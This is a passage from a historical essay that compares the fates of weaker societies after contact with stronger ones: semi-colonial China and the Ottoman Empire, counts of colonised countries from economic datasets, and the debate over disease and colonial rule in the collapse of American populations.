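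Because of the war, Beijing also lost control of revenue before foreign creditors had taken much of it. Provincial governors raised their own armies and paid for them with the likin, a new tax on goods in transit, and they kept much of that revenue after the fighting ended.

China would not meet the definition of destruction used here even if every death in the Taiping Rebellion counted as a result of contact. It had about 430 million people in 1850, so 20 to 30 million deaths would be 5% to 7% of the population. Japan's invasion of 1937–45 was plainly foreign harm and killed some 15 to 20 million more, but it happened after the 1914 cut-off.

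Blame for China's economic troubles is harder to assign. Marxists and Chinese nationalists have argued that imperialism stifled an economy that could have developed on its own. Modernisation theorists, who were most influential in the 1960s, replied that China needed Western capital and technology and that its leaders missed their chance to use them. Other historians, including Albert Feuerwerker, thought foreigners had reached too little of the country to make much difference either way.

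Osterhammel, in *Semi-Colonialism and Informal Empire in Twentieth-Century China*, complains that writers on all sides infer causes from timing, treating the foreign presence as the cause of Chinese poverty because the two occurred in the same decades. He also objects to assuming that China followed a pattern seen elsewhere, such as foreigners investing in a poor country's mines to export its minerals. Foreigners did put a lot of money into Chinese mines, but the coal mines they dominated did not produce mainly for the world market. The tin, antimony and tungsten mines did, and they had hardly any foreign capital.

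Opium is the clearest case of harm that foreigners forced on China. Dean plays down even this, because the trade flourished before the treaties and the duty on legal opium brought China revenue. This argument leaves out the harm to addicts and their families.

### The Ottoman Empire, 1838–1923

Ottoman sultans created many of the privileges that later weakened their state. From the sixteenth century they gave friendly European countries charters known as capitulations, which let their merchants pay low duties and take disputes to their own consuls. The empire was then at least as strong as any state in Europe, and a sultan could withdraw the privileges. By the nineteenth century European governments were treating them as permanent rights.

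Even a small country could insist on its extraterritorial privileges. In July 1905 a bomb meant for Sultan Abdülhamid II killed 26 people in Istanbul. Edouard Joris, a Belgian, confessed to preparing and placing it, and an Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium said that only its consular court could try him, and the Ottomans eventually released him. Kayaoglu uses such cases to argue that military power alone can't explain extraterritoriality. Belgium had no means of coercing the empire, but it belonged to a group of Western states that upheld one another's privileges.

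In 1838 Sultan Mahmud II needed British support against Muhammad Ali of Egypt, whose army had already beaten his. He signed a trade treaty that banned state monopolies and set duties at 5% on imports and 12% on exports. A second treaty in 1861 raised the import duty to 8% and cut the export duty in stages to 1%. This was an improvement, but any further change still needed foreign consent. Even Adam Block, who represented British and Belgian bondholders in Istanbul, criticised this system. Birdal's *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* quotes him as writing that it deprived the state of "the legitimate means of raising money", without which reform was impossible.

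The European powers formally admitted the Ottoman Empire to their state system in 1856, after the Crimean War. *A Victorian Embarrassment* points out that this implied full sovereignty, which was hard to reconcile with consular courts.

The same war started the empire's foreign debt. Over the next 20 years it borrowed about £200 million on paper, but after discounts and commissions it received little more than half of that. In October 1875 it announced that it would pay only half the interest in cash, and soon it stopped paying altogether. In 1881 it reached a settlement with its creditors, who cut the debt from about £190 million to a little over £100 million. In return the sultan gave a Public Debt Administration, run by the bondholders' delegates, the taxes on salt, spirits, stamps, fish and silk in various districts, along with the tobacco revenue. By 1912 the Administration had more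 employees than the Finance Ministry. But the settlement let the empire borrow again at much lower interest.

According to 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Ottoman Empire)* (2017), in June 1914 the Ottoman government expected revenue of 28.2 million liras, about 14 million of which would go to the Public Debt Administration. The army, navy and gendarmerie needed another 8.5 million, which left less than 6 million for everything else. The government cut salaries so severely that many officials reportedly lived on bread dipped in tea or coffee. It wanted to raise customs duties by four percentage points. France and Russia agreed conditionally, but Britain and Germany blocked the increase because of a dispute over the Baghdad Railway.

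These are the best available figures for foreign control of revenue in the two countries:

| Revenue | Total | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|
| China's recorded central revenue, about 1901 | 77 million taels | About a third came through the foreign-run customs |
| China's salt tax, 1915 | 69.3 million dollars | 51% went to the Boxer indemnity and loan interest; the government received 40% |
| Ottoman state revenue, 1914 estimate | 28.2 million liras | About half went to the Public Debt Administration |

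The first row shows who administered the money, and the other two show where it went. China still received some of the revenue that foreigners administered, so it did not lose the whole third.

Nineteenth-century reforms strengthened the Ottoman state at home. The economic historian Pamuk estimates that they raised its tax revenue from about 3% of national income to more than 10%. But its territory kept shrinking. Greece became independent and France invaded Algeria in 1830. After a war with Russia, the settlement of 1878 made Serbia, Romania and Montenegro independent and Bulgaria largely independent. France took Tunisia in 1881, Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, Italy invaded Libya in 1911, and the Balkan states captured most of the remaining European provinces in 1912–13. Greeks and Bulgarians regarded their part of this as liberation from foreign rule, so it would be odd to count it simply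 as harm to a weaker society.

When war broke out in Europe in August 1914, the Ottoman Empire suspended payments on its foreign debt. In September it announced the end of the capitulations. All the powers protested, including Germany, which was already the empire's secret ally. The French and British members of the Public Debt Administration had expected a shortage of money to keep the Ottomans out of the war. But Germany lent the Ottomans gold, and in November they entered the war against their two main creditors.

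The Ottomans lost the First World War, and Allied troops occupied Istanbul. The Treaty of Sèvres in 1920 would have restored the capitulations (legal and trading privileges for foreigners), put Ottoman finances under a foreign commission and divided up much of Anatolia. Turkish nationalists under Mustafa Kemal rejected it and defeated a Greek invasion in 1922. The Treaty of Lausanne in 1923 recognised Turkey, ended the capitulations and divided the Ottoman debt among the states that had replaced the empire. Turkey had to keep its tariffs fixed until 1929, and it made its last payment on the debt in 1954.

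Ottoman leaders committed one of the worst crimes of these years against their own population. From 1915 they deported and massacred the empire's Armenians, killing perhaps a million people. They did this during the First World War, when they feared that foreign powers would partition the empire.

### Informal empire

Historians use "informal empire" for control without annexation. Attard's *Informal Empire* shows that writers had used imperial metaphors for Britain's position in the world since the early nineteenth century, though Gallagher and Robinson made the term central to the subject. They compared studying only the official colonies to judging an iceberg by the part above water. By 1913 less than half of Britain's foreign investment was inside its formal empire. They described British policy throughout the nineteenth century as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with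 rule when necessary". Free-trade treaties like those with China and the Ottomans were one of Britain's most common tools, and it resorted to occupation when these methods failed, as in Egypt.

The historian D. C. M. Platt objected that mid-Victorian governments had a much narrower idea of their duties and mostly wanted fair access for British traders. Dean tested the theory of informal empire against trade figures. China supplied 13.8% of Britain's imports in 1800 but only 3.2% in 1870, and it never took more than about 4% of British exports in the years he lists. He accepts that Britain had considerable political, legal and military influence in China, but he thinks an informal empire must also bring the stronger country clear economic benefits and effectively subordinate the weaker one's economy, and he finds neither. He adds that Chinese dynasties had a long tradition of employing foreigners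 in government, so Hart's position was less strange to them than it looks now.

Dean's figures are good evidence that the China trade disappointed British merchants, but much weaker evidence that China kept control of its affairs, because foreigners can take over a country's tariffs and courts even if they make little money there. His study also ends in 1870, before the large indemnities and loans, and Osterhammel places the peak of informal foreign influence between 1911 and 1931.

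Osterhammel is more useful for classification because he lists ten features of informal empire and treats them as matters of degree. The stronger country avoids direct rule but can veto domestic policies that threaten its interests. It can also set the broad lines of foreign policy, keeps armed force within reach, controls much of the public finance and works through local rulers who benefit from the arrangement. The Ottomans' decision of 1914 does not fit the foreign policy feature well. China fits better after 1901, when there were foreign troops in its capital.

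### How the foreign courts closed

Lenin regarded semi-colonial status as a stage on the way to full colonisation, while the economist J. A. Hobson thought it could last. Kayaoglu's list of 16 places where Britain had extraterritorial courts allows a rough test:

| How British extraterritoriality ended | Places |
|---|---|
| Occupation or protectorate (11) | Algeria, Tunisia, Zanzibar, Tonga, Madagascar, Samoa, Congo, Korea, Morocco, Tripoli, Egypt |
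| Negotiation (5) | Japan 1899, Turkey 1923, Iran 1928, Thailand 1937, China 1943 |

The list covers only places that had British courts and were not yet colonies, so it doesn't show what happened to societies that Europeans conquered directly. Lenin was right about 11 of the 16 places (69%), which were later conquered, often by a country other than Britain. Among the other five, the arrangement lasted 43 years in Japan and about 80 to 110 years in the rest.

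Kayaoglu argues that Western states gave up their consular courts in Japan, Turkey and China because these countries built legal systems that Westerners recognised as law. This fits Japan well, since its new codes preceded its treaty revision, but it fits Turkey and China less well. The Ottomans had adopted a commercial code based on French law in 1850 and a penal code in 1858, and still had consular courts in 1914. Turkey got the courts abolished at Lausanne after a military victory, three years before it adopted its Swiss-based civil code. China had reorganised its law by the early 1930s, but Britain and the United States kept their courts there until they needed China as an ally against Japan. Legal reform removed the main excuse for the courts, but the timing of their closure seems to have depended on war.

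### Survival or subordination?

Whether these two cases count as survival depends on which powers a society must keep:

| | China, early 1914 | Ottoman Empire, early 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Own rulers and army | Yes | Yes |
| Could set its import duties | No | No |
| Could try most Westerners in its own courts | No | No |
| Controlled its main revenues | Only in part | About half |
| Foreign garrison in the capital | Yes | No |

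China and the Ottoman Empire both survived contact if survival means that a people keeps its own rulers, army and recognition as a state, and that most of its population lives. *Improvisations on a Semicolonial Theme* (2010) gives the main reason to count China, which is that it kept sovereignty over nearly all its territory and never became a subject nation. The case is stronger if the test includes later recovery, because China and Turkey both regained control of their tariffs and courts.

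China and the Ottoman Empire count as cases of subordination if foreigners could block changes to the tariff, exempt their own citizens from local law or take the first share of major taxes. Both countries met all three conditions in early 1914, so semi-colonial is the right category at that date. Calling them independent would hide how little their finance ministers could decide, but they were not subjugated as India was.

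Using a later date would reclassify China as independent but split the Ottoman case. Turkey was independent by 1930, but Britain and France had taken over most of the empire's Arab provinces after 1918. The people of Damascus lived under a semi-colonial empire in 1914 and under direct French control ten years later, so counting only the government in Istanbul and its Turkish successor would leave them out.

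## What share of the weaker societies were destroyed, subjugated or left independent?

Western European states colonised 92 of 111 present-day countries outside Europe (83%) at some time between 1462 and 1945, according to *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012). The paper examines why some countries became colonies and others did not. It applies one rule to every country, as a base rate requires, but covers only overseas empires run from Western Europe. A base rate for how often weaker societies lost their independence to any stronger society would need a new count.

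### The rule and the 19 exceptions

The sample covers non-European countries with more than half a million people for which the economists had data. These countries contain 95.4% of the population outside Europe. A country counts as colonised if Belgium, England, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal or Spain took over most of its present territory. Its colonisation date is the first year in which colonial rule was effective over at least 20% of that territory. Australia's date is therefore 1820, although British settlers landed in 1788. Indirect rule through local princes counts, as do the territories that the League of Nations assigned to Britain and France after the First World War, but a "sphere of influence" does not.

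Nineteen countries escaped colonisation under this rule:

| What happened to them | Countries |
|---|---|
| Russia ruled them | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |
| Japan ruled them | South Korea, Taiwan |
| Semi-colonial in 1914 | China, Iran, Thailand, Turkey |
| None of these | Afghanistan, Japan, Liberia, Mongolia, Nepal, Saudi Arabia |

The working paper's conclusion counts 93 colonies (39 colonised before 1842 and 54 later) and 18 countries that were never colonised, but the dates in its country list give 38, 54 and 19. The extra colony is probably Taiwan, where the Dutch and Spanish had small settlements in the 1600s. The economists treat Taiwan as uncolonised in their main analysis but as colonised in 1624 in one of their checks.

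Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman later published part of the work as *Who was colonized and when?* (2016), a journal article that keeps the main finding, that societies with longer histories of farming and statehood were less likely to become colonies. The recounts below all start from the country list in the working paper.

### Recounting the exceptions

Russia annexed what are now Georgia, Azerbaijan and Armenia between 1801 and 1828, and by 1885 it had conquered most of Central Asia. Ertan and colleagues leave these countries out because Russia expanded overland, but they accept that Western Europeans might have colonised some of them if the Russian Empire had not existed. Japan ruled Taiwan and Korea until 1945. Which stronger state did the conquering makes little difference to a base rate, and adding these nine countries raises the subjugated share from 83% to 91%.

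China, Turkey and Siam were semi-colonial in early 1914, for the reasons given earlier. Iran was in much the same position. Russia had imposed a 5% tariff and consular courts on it in 1828, and in 1907 Britain and Russia divided it into spheres of influence without consulting its government.

Cape Verde and Mauritius should not be among the 92 colonies, because they had no inhabitants when Europeans settled them. Whether to count Ethiopia is a matter of judgement. It counts as colonised because Italy took it in 1936, but that was after the 1914 cut-off used here, and Ethiopia lost its independence for only five years. *Land productivity and colonization* (2022), a later study of 136 countries, stops in 1922, before the Italian conquest.

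Each row of this table keeps the changes made in the rows above it:

| Change | Subjugated | Semi-colonial | Independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coding | 92 (83%) | not used | 19 (17%) | 111 |
| Add countries ruled by Russia or Japan | 101 (91%) | not used | 10 (9%) | 111 |
| Move China, Turkey and Iran | 101 (91%) | 3 (3%) | 7 (6%) | 111 |
| Move Siam | 101 (91%) | 4 (4%) | 6 (5%) | 111 |
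| Drop Cape Verde and Mauritius | 99 (91%) | 4 (4%) | 6 (6%) | 109 |
| Treat Ethiopia as independent | 98 (90%) | 4 (4%) | 7 (6%) | 109 |

The subjugated share hardly changes after the first correction. The independent share falls from 17% to 6%, and even 6% is generous because it includes doubtful cases. Afghanistan let Britain run its foreign policy until 1919. Mongolia belonged to the Chinese empire until 1911, and Saudi Arabia did not exist until 1932. Black American settlers founded Liberia, and their descendants ruled the indigenous majority until 1980. Foreign officials supervised Liberia's customs revenue from 1912. Nepal had lost a third of its land. A strict reader could reasonably count only Japan as fully independent after meeting the industrial powers, which would be 1 case in 109.

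A second dataset gives a similar total. *Introducing COLDAT* (Becker 2019) combines four earlier sources on eight European empires and applies them to 151 present-day states outside Europe. It lists 165 colonisations of 128 different states (85%), since many states had more than one coloniser. Adding the 11 present-day states that Russia or Japan ruled, including North and South Korea, makes 139 (92%).

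Two errors in that total cancel out. Becker's list wrongly includes Thailand as a French colony from 1867 to 1941, probably because Thailand seized part of French-ruled Cambodia in 1941. It omits South Sudan, which Britain governed, because South Sudan became a state only in 2011. The list is also inconsistent about protected states. It counts Bhutan as a British colony from 1910, when Britain took charge of its foreign relations, but not Afghanistan, which had a similar arrangement.

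The dates of colonial rule are uncertain and vary between sources. Becker found starting years for Portuguese rule in Mozambique ranging from 1505, when the Portuguese had little more than a foothold on the coast, to 1885. Ertan and colleagues chose 1750. These differences affect how long colonial rule seems to have lasted, but seldom whether a country counts as colonised.

### How many were destroyed

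Neither dataset records how many people died, so the number of destroyed societies has to come from other evidence. All 25 countries in the Americas are plausible cases. Most historians think the indigenous population of the Americas fell by well over half in the 150 years after 1492, though they disagree about its original size, and the rate of loss varied from place to place. Australia also qualifies. New Zealand and Fiji are borderline, since their indigenous populations fell by perhaps half before recovering.

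With those 26 countries moved to a category of their own, the 109 cases look like this:

| Worst outcome | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 26 | 24% |
| Subjugation without destruction | 72 | 66% |
| Semi-colonial status | 4 | 4% |
| Independence | 7 | 6% |

The figure for destruction is the least certain in the table because it applies a regional pattern to whole countries. But it measures what happened at the time, while the other available measure uses the ancestry of people alive today. The economists Louis Putterman and David Weil estimated where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. According to Ertan and colleagues, Putterman and Weil found that less than a tenth of the population's ancestry is indigenous in 11.5% of countries.

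Putterman and Weil's sample has about 165 countries, so 11.5% is about 19 of them. The sample includes about 40 European countries, where no population was replaced on this scale. Without them, the share would be about 15%.

The 11.5% figure measures population replacement, which overlaps with destruction but is not the same. Mexico lost most of its people after the Spanish conquest, so the table above counts it as destroyed. It does not count as a case of replacement, because the survivors had many descendants, often with Europeans, and a large part of the present population's ancestry is indigenous. A place can also have little or no indigenous ancestry without a people having been destroyed. Mauritius has none because nobody lived there before the settlers came, and Singapore has little because immigrants far outnumbered the small Malay population that the British found. The figure is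 best read as a rough guide to how often newcomers permanently took a people's place.

### What present-day borders hide

The list of 111 includes Tasmanians only within a single entry for Australia, along with mainland peoples who fared much better. The Moriori come under New Zealand, which has a colonisation date of 1840, five years after the Māori invasion of the Chatham Islands. Hawaii comes under the United States, which has a date of 1650, more than two centuries before the American annexation of Hawaii. The list omits the Canary Islanders because their islands belong to Spain and the sample excludes Europe.

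Counting by country also leaves out mass killings within countries classed as subjugated. Germany took Namibia in 1884, and between 1904 and 1908 its troops killed most of the Herero people and about half of the Nama. Neither people is counted as a destroyed society, because Namibia's population as a whole survived.

Some large events count several times. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire has separate entries for Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia. Britain and France's division of the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces after one war has five entries, for Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria.

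Counting by present-day borders also makes some of the survivors look more successful than they were. Siam gave up nearly half the territory it claimed, but most of that land is now in Laos, Cambodia and Malaysia, which count as separate colonies, so present-day Thailand appears to have lost nothing. Turkey similarly looks unharmed because the provinces the Ottomans lost are now other countries.

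The data can also omit successful resistance. Ertan and colleagues mention that the ruler of Oman drove out the Portuguese in 1650, one of several cases in which an Asian power expelled a would-be coloniser, but Oman is not among their 111 countries. The Mapuche in southern Chile held out for more than three centuries, but the dataset lists 1540 as the colonisation date for all of Chile.

All of these problems arise because the list starts from countries that exist now, which are partly a result of the conquests it is meant to measure. A people that was destroyed rarely has a country of its own today, so the list probably understates destruction, though it may also miss small societies that stayed independent for a long time and then joined a larger state peacefully.

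### Counting states, peoples and populations

Counting the states that existed before colonisation avoids some of this. The usual reference list is the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)*, but for 1820 it has only 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas. To qualify, a state generally had to host diplomats from both Britain and France, according to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*. The list leaves out almost every society that Europeans later conquered in Asia and Africa, so a base rate of colonisation calculated from its 1820 entries would be close to zero.

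The sociologist David Strang showed in *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion* (1991) that polities which Western states recognised as sovereign were much less likely to be colonised than those they did not recognise. A list that requires recognition is therefore especially misleading, because it selects the polities with the best chance of staying independent.

An alternative test by the political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths requires a state to have at least 10,000 people, control over much of its territory, control of its foreign relations and recognition by neighbouring states, according to Our World in Data's *Sovereign state*. By this test the world had about 219 states in 1820, compared with 193 to 196 today. In *Before Colonization* (2025), Butcher and Griffiths describe South Asia, West Africa and Southeast Asia as dense systems of states and call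 what followed "mass state death".

By around the First World War, their count roughly matches the Correlates of War list, which then had a little over 40 states. So the number of states fell by roughly 80% in a century. German and Italian unification removed dozens of states and local wars removed others, so colonisation did not cause the whole decline. New states also appeared in Latin America and the Balkans, so the number of older states that disappeared was larger than the net fall.

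*States and their international relations since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) presents an earlier version of the data, which lists 482 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2016. About 195 states exist now, so around 60% of the entries have ended, for various reasons. Some states, including Korea, Cambodia and Fiji, returned after colonial rule.

The starting year also affects this count. The Asian Review of Books notes that the Mughal Empire's decline in the eighteenth century left South Asia with many more states than before. A count beginning in 1700 would start with fewer states there and record fewer state deaths. Many non-European states also had vassals that ran most of their own affairs, so a historian can count Siam and its Lao tributaries as one state or as several. Butcher and Griffiths found that this kind of loose, overlapping rule was normal.

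Nobody has a worldwide list of peoples, but the example of Australia shows how using one could change the percentages. Suppose the single Australian entry were replaced by 200 peoples, all of whom lost their self-government. Then, in the original sample of 111 with the countries ruled by Russia and Japan included, 300 of 310 cases (97%) would be subjugated or destroyed. The share destroyed could be anywhere from 8%, if no Australian people met the definition of "destroyed", to 73%, if all of them did.

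Counting people instead of countries has the opposite effect. On Angus Maddison's population estimates, about 820 million people lived outside Europe in 1820, and about 380 million of them were in China. These are approximate shares, with each present-day country's 1820 population placed under its later outcome:

| Later outcome | Share of countries | Share of people in 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed or subjugated | 90% | 46% |
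| Semi-colonial | 4% | 49% |
| Independent | 6% | 5% |

By population, the most common outcome was semi-colonial status, almost entirely because of China. One reason to count societies equally is that a small island and the Qing Empire each made one set of decisions about how to deal with foreigners. The second column is the better guide to what happened to a typical person in a weaker society. But weighting by 1820 population understates destruction in the Americas, because most of the deaths there had already happened.

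The share can also be measured by land area. Ertan and colleagues write that before the Second World War about two fifths of the world's land was in colonies, dependencies or dominions (self-governing countries within the British Empire, such as Canada), and another third had been colonised earlier and was already independent. Together, these areas made up nearly three quarters of all land, with Europe included in the total.

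### 1914 and today

Every count so far has used the worst thing that happened to a country. A snapshot on a particular date gives very different results:

| Status of the 111 countries | Early 1914 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Under an outside power | 75 (68%) | 1 (1%) |
| Self-governing after a period of outside rule | 25 (23%) | 100 (90%) |
| Semi-colonial | 4 (4%) | 0 |
| Self-governing and never under outside rule | 7 (6%) | 10 (9%) |

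Of the 75 countries, 61 were under Western European or American control, seven were under Russia, two were under Japan and five were still Ottoman. The 25 self-governing countries are the United States, 20 Latin American republics and four British dominions. Some of these were not fully self-governing; American officials collected the Dominican Republic's customs duties, for example. Hong Kong, which Britain returned to China in 1997, is the only place in the last column that does not govern itself as a separate country. Ethiopia changes rows because of the Italian occupation, and four semi-colonial countries move into the last row because no foreign power ever governed the whole of them.

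The base rate depends on when outcomes are counted. Most technologically weaker societies were under foreign rule in 1914, but nearly all of the same countries are independent today.

Colonial rule lasted 149 years on average in the 92 countries that Ertan and colleagues count as colonised, ranging from five years in Ethiopia to 513 in Cape Verde. After 149 years, most of the people who had lived under colonial rule had died before it ended. Independence regained that late counts as a recovery if the question is about a society's eventual fate, but not if it is about the lives of the people who meet the stronger party.

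Independence came in waves. *Decolonization and Revolution* (Klose, 2014) divides decolonization into four phases between 1776 and 1991, and *Decolonization* (Jansen and Osterhammel, 2017) places the decisive phase in the three decades after the Second World War. A count made in 1945 would therefore be much closer to the 1914 count than to today's.

Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, found that the rate of independence varied greatly between historical periods but hardly at all with a colony's age. He concluded that the main causes lay outside the individual colonies. In a comparison of the British and French empires, he also argued that his earlier work had linked decolonisation to the spread of citizenship in the ruling countries, because it is hard to defend equal rights at home and deny them abroad. Colonised people fought hard for independence in Algeria,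 Vietnam and elsewhere, but if Strang is right, their chances depended heavily on changes among their rulers, and the high rate of recovery is partly due to conditions in twentieth-century Europe.

### Who regained independence

A colony's independence did not always return power to the people who had lost it. In many cases, as Ertan and colleagues put it, the descendants of the colonisers became independent, "so that the process of colonization was never really reversed". Leaving out Cape Verde and Mauritius, 99 of the 111 countries came under outside rule at some time. They can be sorted by who took over when that rule ended:

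| Who took over | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The colonised population | 67 | 68% |
| Settlers and their descendants | 24 | 24% |
| Descendants of enslaved or indentured workers | 4 | 4% |
| Other cases | 4 | 4% |

The 24 settler cases are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Brazil and the 18 Spanish-speaking republics of the Americas. In Spanish America, people of Spanish descent led most of the new governments, although many of their soldiers were indigenous or of mixed descent. The four cases in the second group are Haiti, Jamaica, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago. The other cases are Hong Kong, which went to China, and Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, where most people were recent immigrants or descendants of immigrants when outside rule ended.

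Settler independence could make things worse for indigenous people. Chile counts as independent from 1818, but the Chilean republic, not Spain, finally conquered the Mapuche in the 1880s. Argentina took Patagonia from its indigenous peoples in the same years. After 1783 the United States expanded across the continent much faster than Britain had allowed its colonists to.

In some settler states, subjugated peoples later gained political power. South Africa's Black majority gained the vote in 1994, which would move the country from the second row of the table to the first. In Bolivia, where a large part of the population is indigenous, Evo Morales became the first indigenous president in 2006, almost 500 years after the Spanish conquest.

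The division between the rows closely follows the earlier one between destruction and subjugation. Of the 73 countries that came under outside rule without losing most of their people, 67 returned to the control of the colonised population when that rule ended. None of the 26 destroyed ones did. Jamaica, for example, became independent in 1962, when no Taíno society remained on the island. This pattern is partly true by construction, since the deaths left so much room for settlers and the workers they brought in. Decolonisation is the best evidence that defeat can be temporary, but almost all of that evidence comes from places where the defeated were still the majority.

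## How much of the destruction was caused by disease?

Most of the indigenous people who died in the Americas in the century after 1492 probably died of diseases from Europe and Africa, often while also facing hunger, war or forced labour. This makes it harder to use the record of contact as evidence about AI, because AI systems don't carry diseases such as smallpox, and 25 of the 26 present-day countries whose peoples suffered destruction are in the Americas. Historians agree that disease was a major cause of the deaths, but they disagree about why it killed so many people and how many would have survived if the newcomers had left them alone.

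### Virgin-soil epidemics

The historian Alfred Crosby popularized the idea of virgin-soil epidemics (outbreaks among people new to a disease) in a 1976 article, and smallpox in Mexico is the best-documented example. People who survive smallpox are immune for life. In sixteenth-century Spain nearly everyone caught it in childhood, so most adults were immune and could nurse the sick. In Mexico nobody was immune, so whole households fell ill together, and some people died of hunger because nobody could feed them.

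McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, calculates the minimum effect of an outbreak among people of all ages. If children are a third of the population and normally only they catch the disease, such an outbreak triples the death rate, even if each case is no more dangerous. Lack of nursing raises the death rate further. McCaa cites an epidemic among the Hopi in 1898–99. Of 421 infected people who accepted care, 24 died (6%). In a settlement half as large that refused care, 163 died (74%). The nurses had no cure and could do little more than keep people fed, warm and clean. The two groups chose whether to accept care, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

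### How many people died in the Americas

Nobody counted the population of the Americas before Europeans arrived, so scholars estimate it from tribute lists, reports of army sizes, baptism records, ruined houses and the amount of food the land could produce. Their estimates for Hispaniola range from 60,000 to 8 million, although most rely on the same eyewitness, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas.

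Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published population estimates for seven regions. They calculated a total for every possible combination of one estimate per region. The median total was 60.5 million people in 1492, and half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. For 1600, they used 6 million, the median of five earlier estimates, which gave a fall of 90%.

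The real uncertainty is wider than that range. Koch and colleagues did not judge which estimates were better. They also treated the regions as independent, although a scholar who assumes heavy early losses in Mexico will probably assume them in Peru too.

Other estimates for the whole hemisphere run from Alfred Kroeber's 8.4 million to Henry Dobyns's 112 million, with Ángel Rosenblat, Colin Clark and William Denevan in between:

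| Estimate | Population in 1492 | Loss if 6 million remained in 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 million | 29% |
| Rosenblat | 13.4 million | 55% |
| Clark | about 40 million | 85% |
| Denevan | 54 million | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 million | 90% |
| Dobyns | 112 million | 95% |

The two lowest estimates of the population before contact are based on early colonial counts, so they miss people who died before the counting began. The other estimates all imply a loss of 85% to 95%. The number of survivors is also uncertain. Estimates for 1600 to 1700 go as high as 14.4 million, which would lower the loss to 76% if the population before contact was 60.5 million.

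Genetic evidence also suggests a very large loss. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* (2021) reports that effective population size, a measure of how many people passed on their genes, fell by about 90% on average over the last 20 generations. The declines ranged from 59% on the Pacific coast of South America to over 99% among some Mexican groups.

These figures measure total population decline, not just deaths from disease. Koch and colleagues attribute the whole 90% to European epidemics in their summary, but later in the paper they add war, slavery and famine. A population also shrinks when people have fewer children, and the recorded indigenous population shrinks when officials start counting some of its members as mixed.

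### Mexico after 1520

Smallpox reached the Mexican mainland in April or May 1520 with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés. The disease reached Tenochtitlan that September or October, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had expelled them, after 80 days on the throne. It also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had argued for keeping the alliance with Cortés. So many other rulers died that Cortés was able to appoint their successors.

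McCaa concludes that the death rate in Mexico's 1520 smallpox epidemic was several times the European one but lower than half. The historian Francis Brooks had argued in 1993 that the outbreak was mild, like those in Europe, and that later writers had copied a story of catastrophe from the Franciscan friar Motolinía. McCaa checked a much larger set of sources in Spanish and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and found too many separate reports of mass death for Brooks to be right. The annals of one town, Tecamachalco, give smallpox as the event of 1520 and leave out the conquest. A conquistador later testified that more than a quarter of the native people had died. Motolinía wrote that half died in some provinces and slightly fewer in others. The often-quoted claim that more than half died in most provinces comes from a careless copy of his work.

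Measles followed in 1531 and killed fewer people. Motolinía credited this partly to advance warning about how to treat it. The worst epidemic, in 1545–48, is known by the Nahuatl word for pestilence, *cocoliztli*. Its cause is uncertain, although geneticists have found *Salmonella* bacteria in the teeth of people who died in it. A second *cocoliztli* epidemic began in 1576.

Koch and colleagues list death rates of 30–50% for the smallpox epidemic of 1520 and 80% for the epidemic of 1545–48. If central Mexico started with 20 million people, those two epidemics would have left between 2 and 2.8 million, and the estimate for 1568 is 2.7 million. These figures are consistent only if births made up for all other deaths between 1520 and 1568, including those from measles, war and forced labour. The 80% figure is therefore probably too high for one disease, or includes deaths from other causes.

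### Germs and colonial rule

Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, objects to the common claim that American Indians had "no immunity" because it can mean several things. They may have lacked protective genes or antibodies from childhood infections, or hunger, exhaustion and stress may have weakened their immune systems. Colonisers were responsible for much of the hunger and exhaustion.

Crosby's 1976 article is closer to this view than many people assume. He played down genetic weakness and stressed malnutrition, social chaos and the lack of childhood exposure. Later writers simplified his argument, and in the 1980s Crosby himself wrote of an Old World "superman" adapted to disease. Jones particularly criticizes Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which says that Indians had neither immune nor genetic resistance to the main killers. Jones accepts that lack of exposure may have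 made people vulnerable, but thinks nobody can measure how much. In his view, the epidemics may have had the same causes as epidemics elsewhere, such as poverty and social stress.

*Beyond Germs* (2015), a book on North America edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, argues that slave raids, war, displacement and hunger killed people directly and also made them more likely to catch diseases and die of them.

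Hispaniola is good evidence for their view. A census in 1508 counted 60,000 indigenous people, far fewer than most estimates of the original population, and smallpox did not reach the island until 1518. Other infections had arrived by 1497, but much of the collapse happened while Spaniards were taking the Taíno's food and forcing them to mine gold. The Jemez towns of New Mexico lost 87% of their people within about a century of first contact in 1541. Archaeologists found that this collapse began only after Franciscan missions opened there in the 1620s, and that occasional contact with Spaniards before then had done little visible damage.

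The lack of recovery is another reason to doubt that disease alone caused the destruction. Koch and colleagues calculate that eight new diseases, each killing 30% of the people still alive, would reduce a population by about 95% if it didn't grow between epidemics. But a population growing by 1% a year would make up a 30% loss in 36 years. Europe lost 30–50% of its people to the Black Death of 1347–51 and had largely recovered two centuries later, even though plague kept returning. By one estimate, central Mexico's indigenous population was still falling in 1650, 130 years after the first smallpox outbreak. Forced labour, lost land and broken families probably kept births low, as exile did for the Tasmanians at Wybalenna.

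### First contacts in Amazonia

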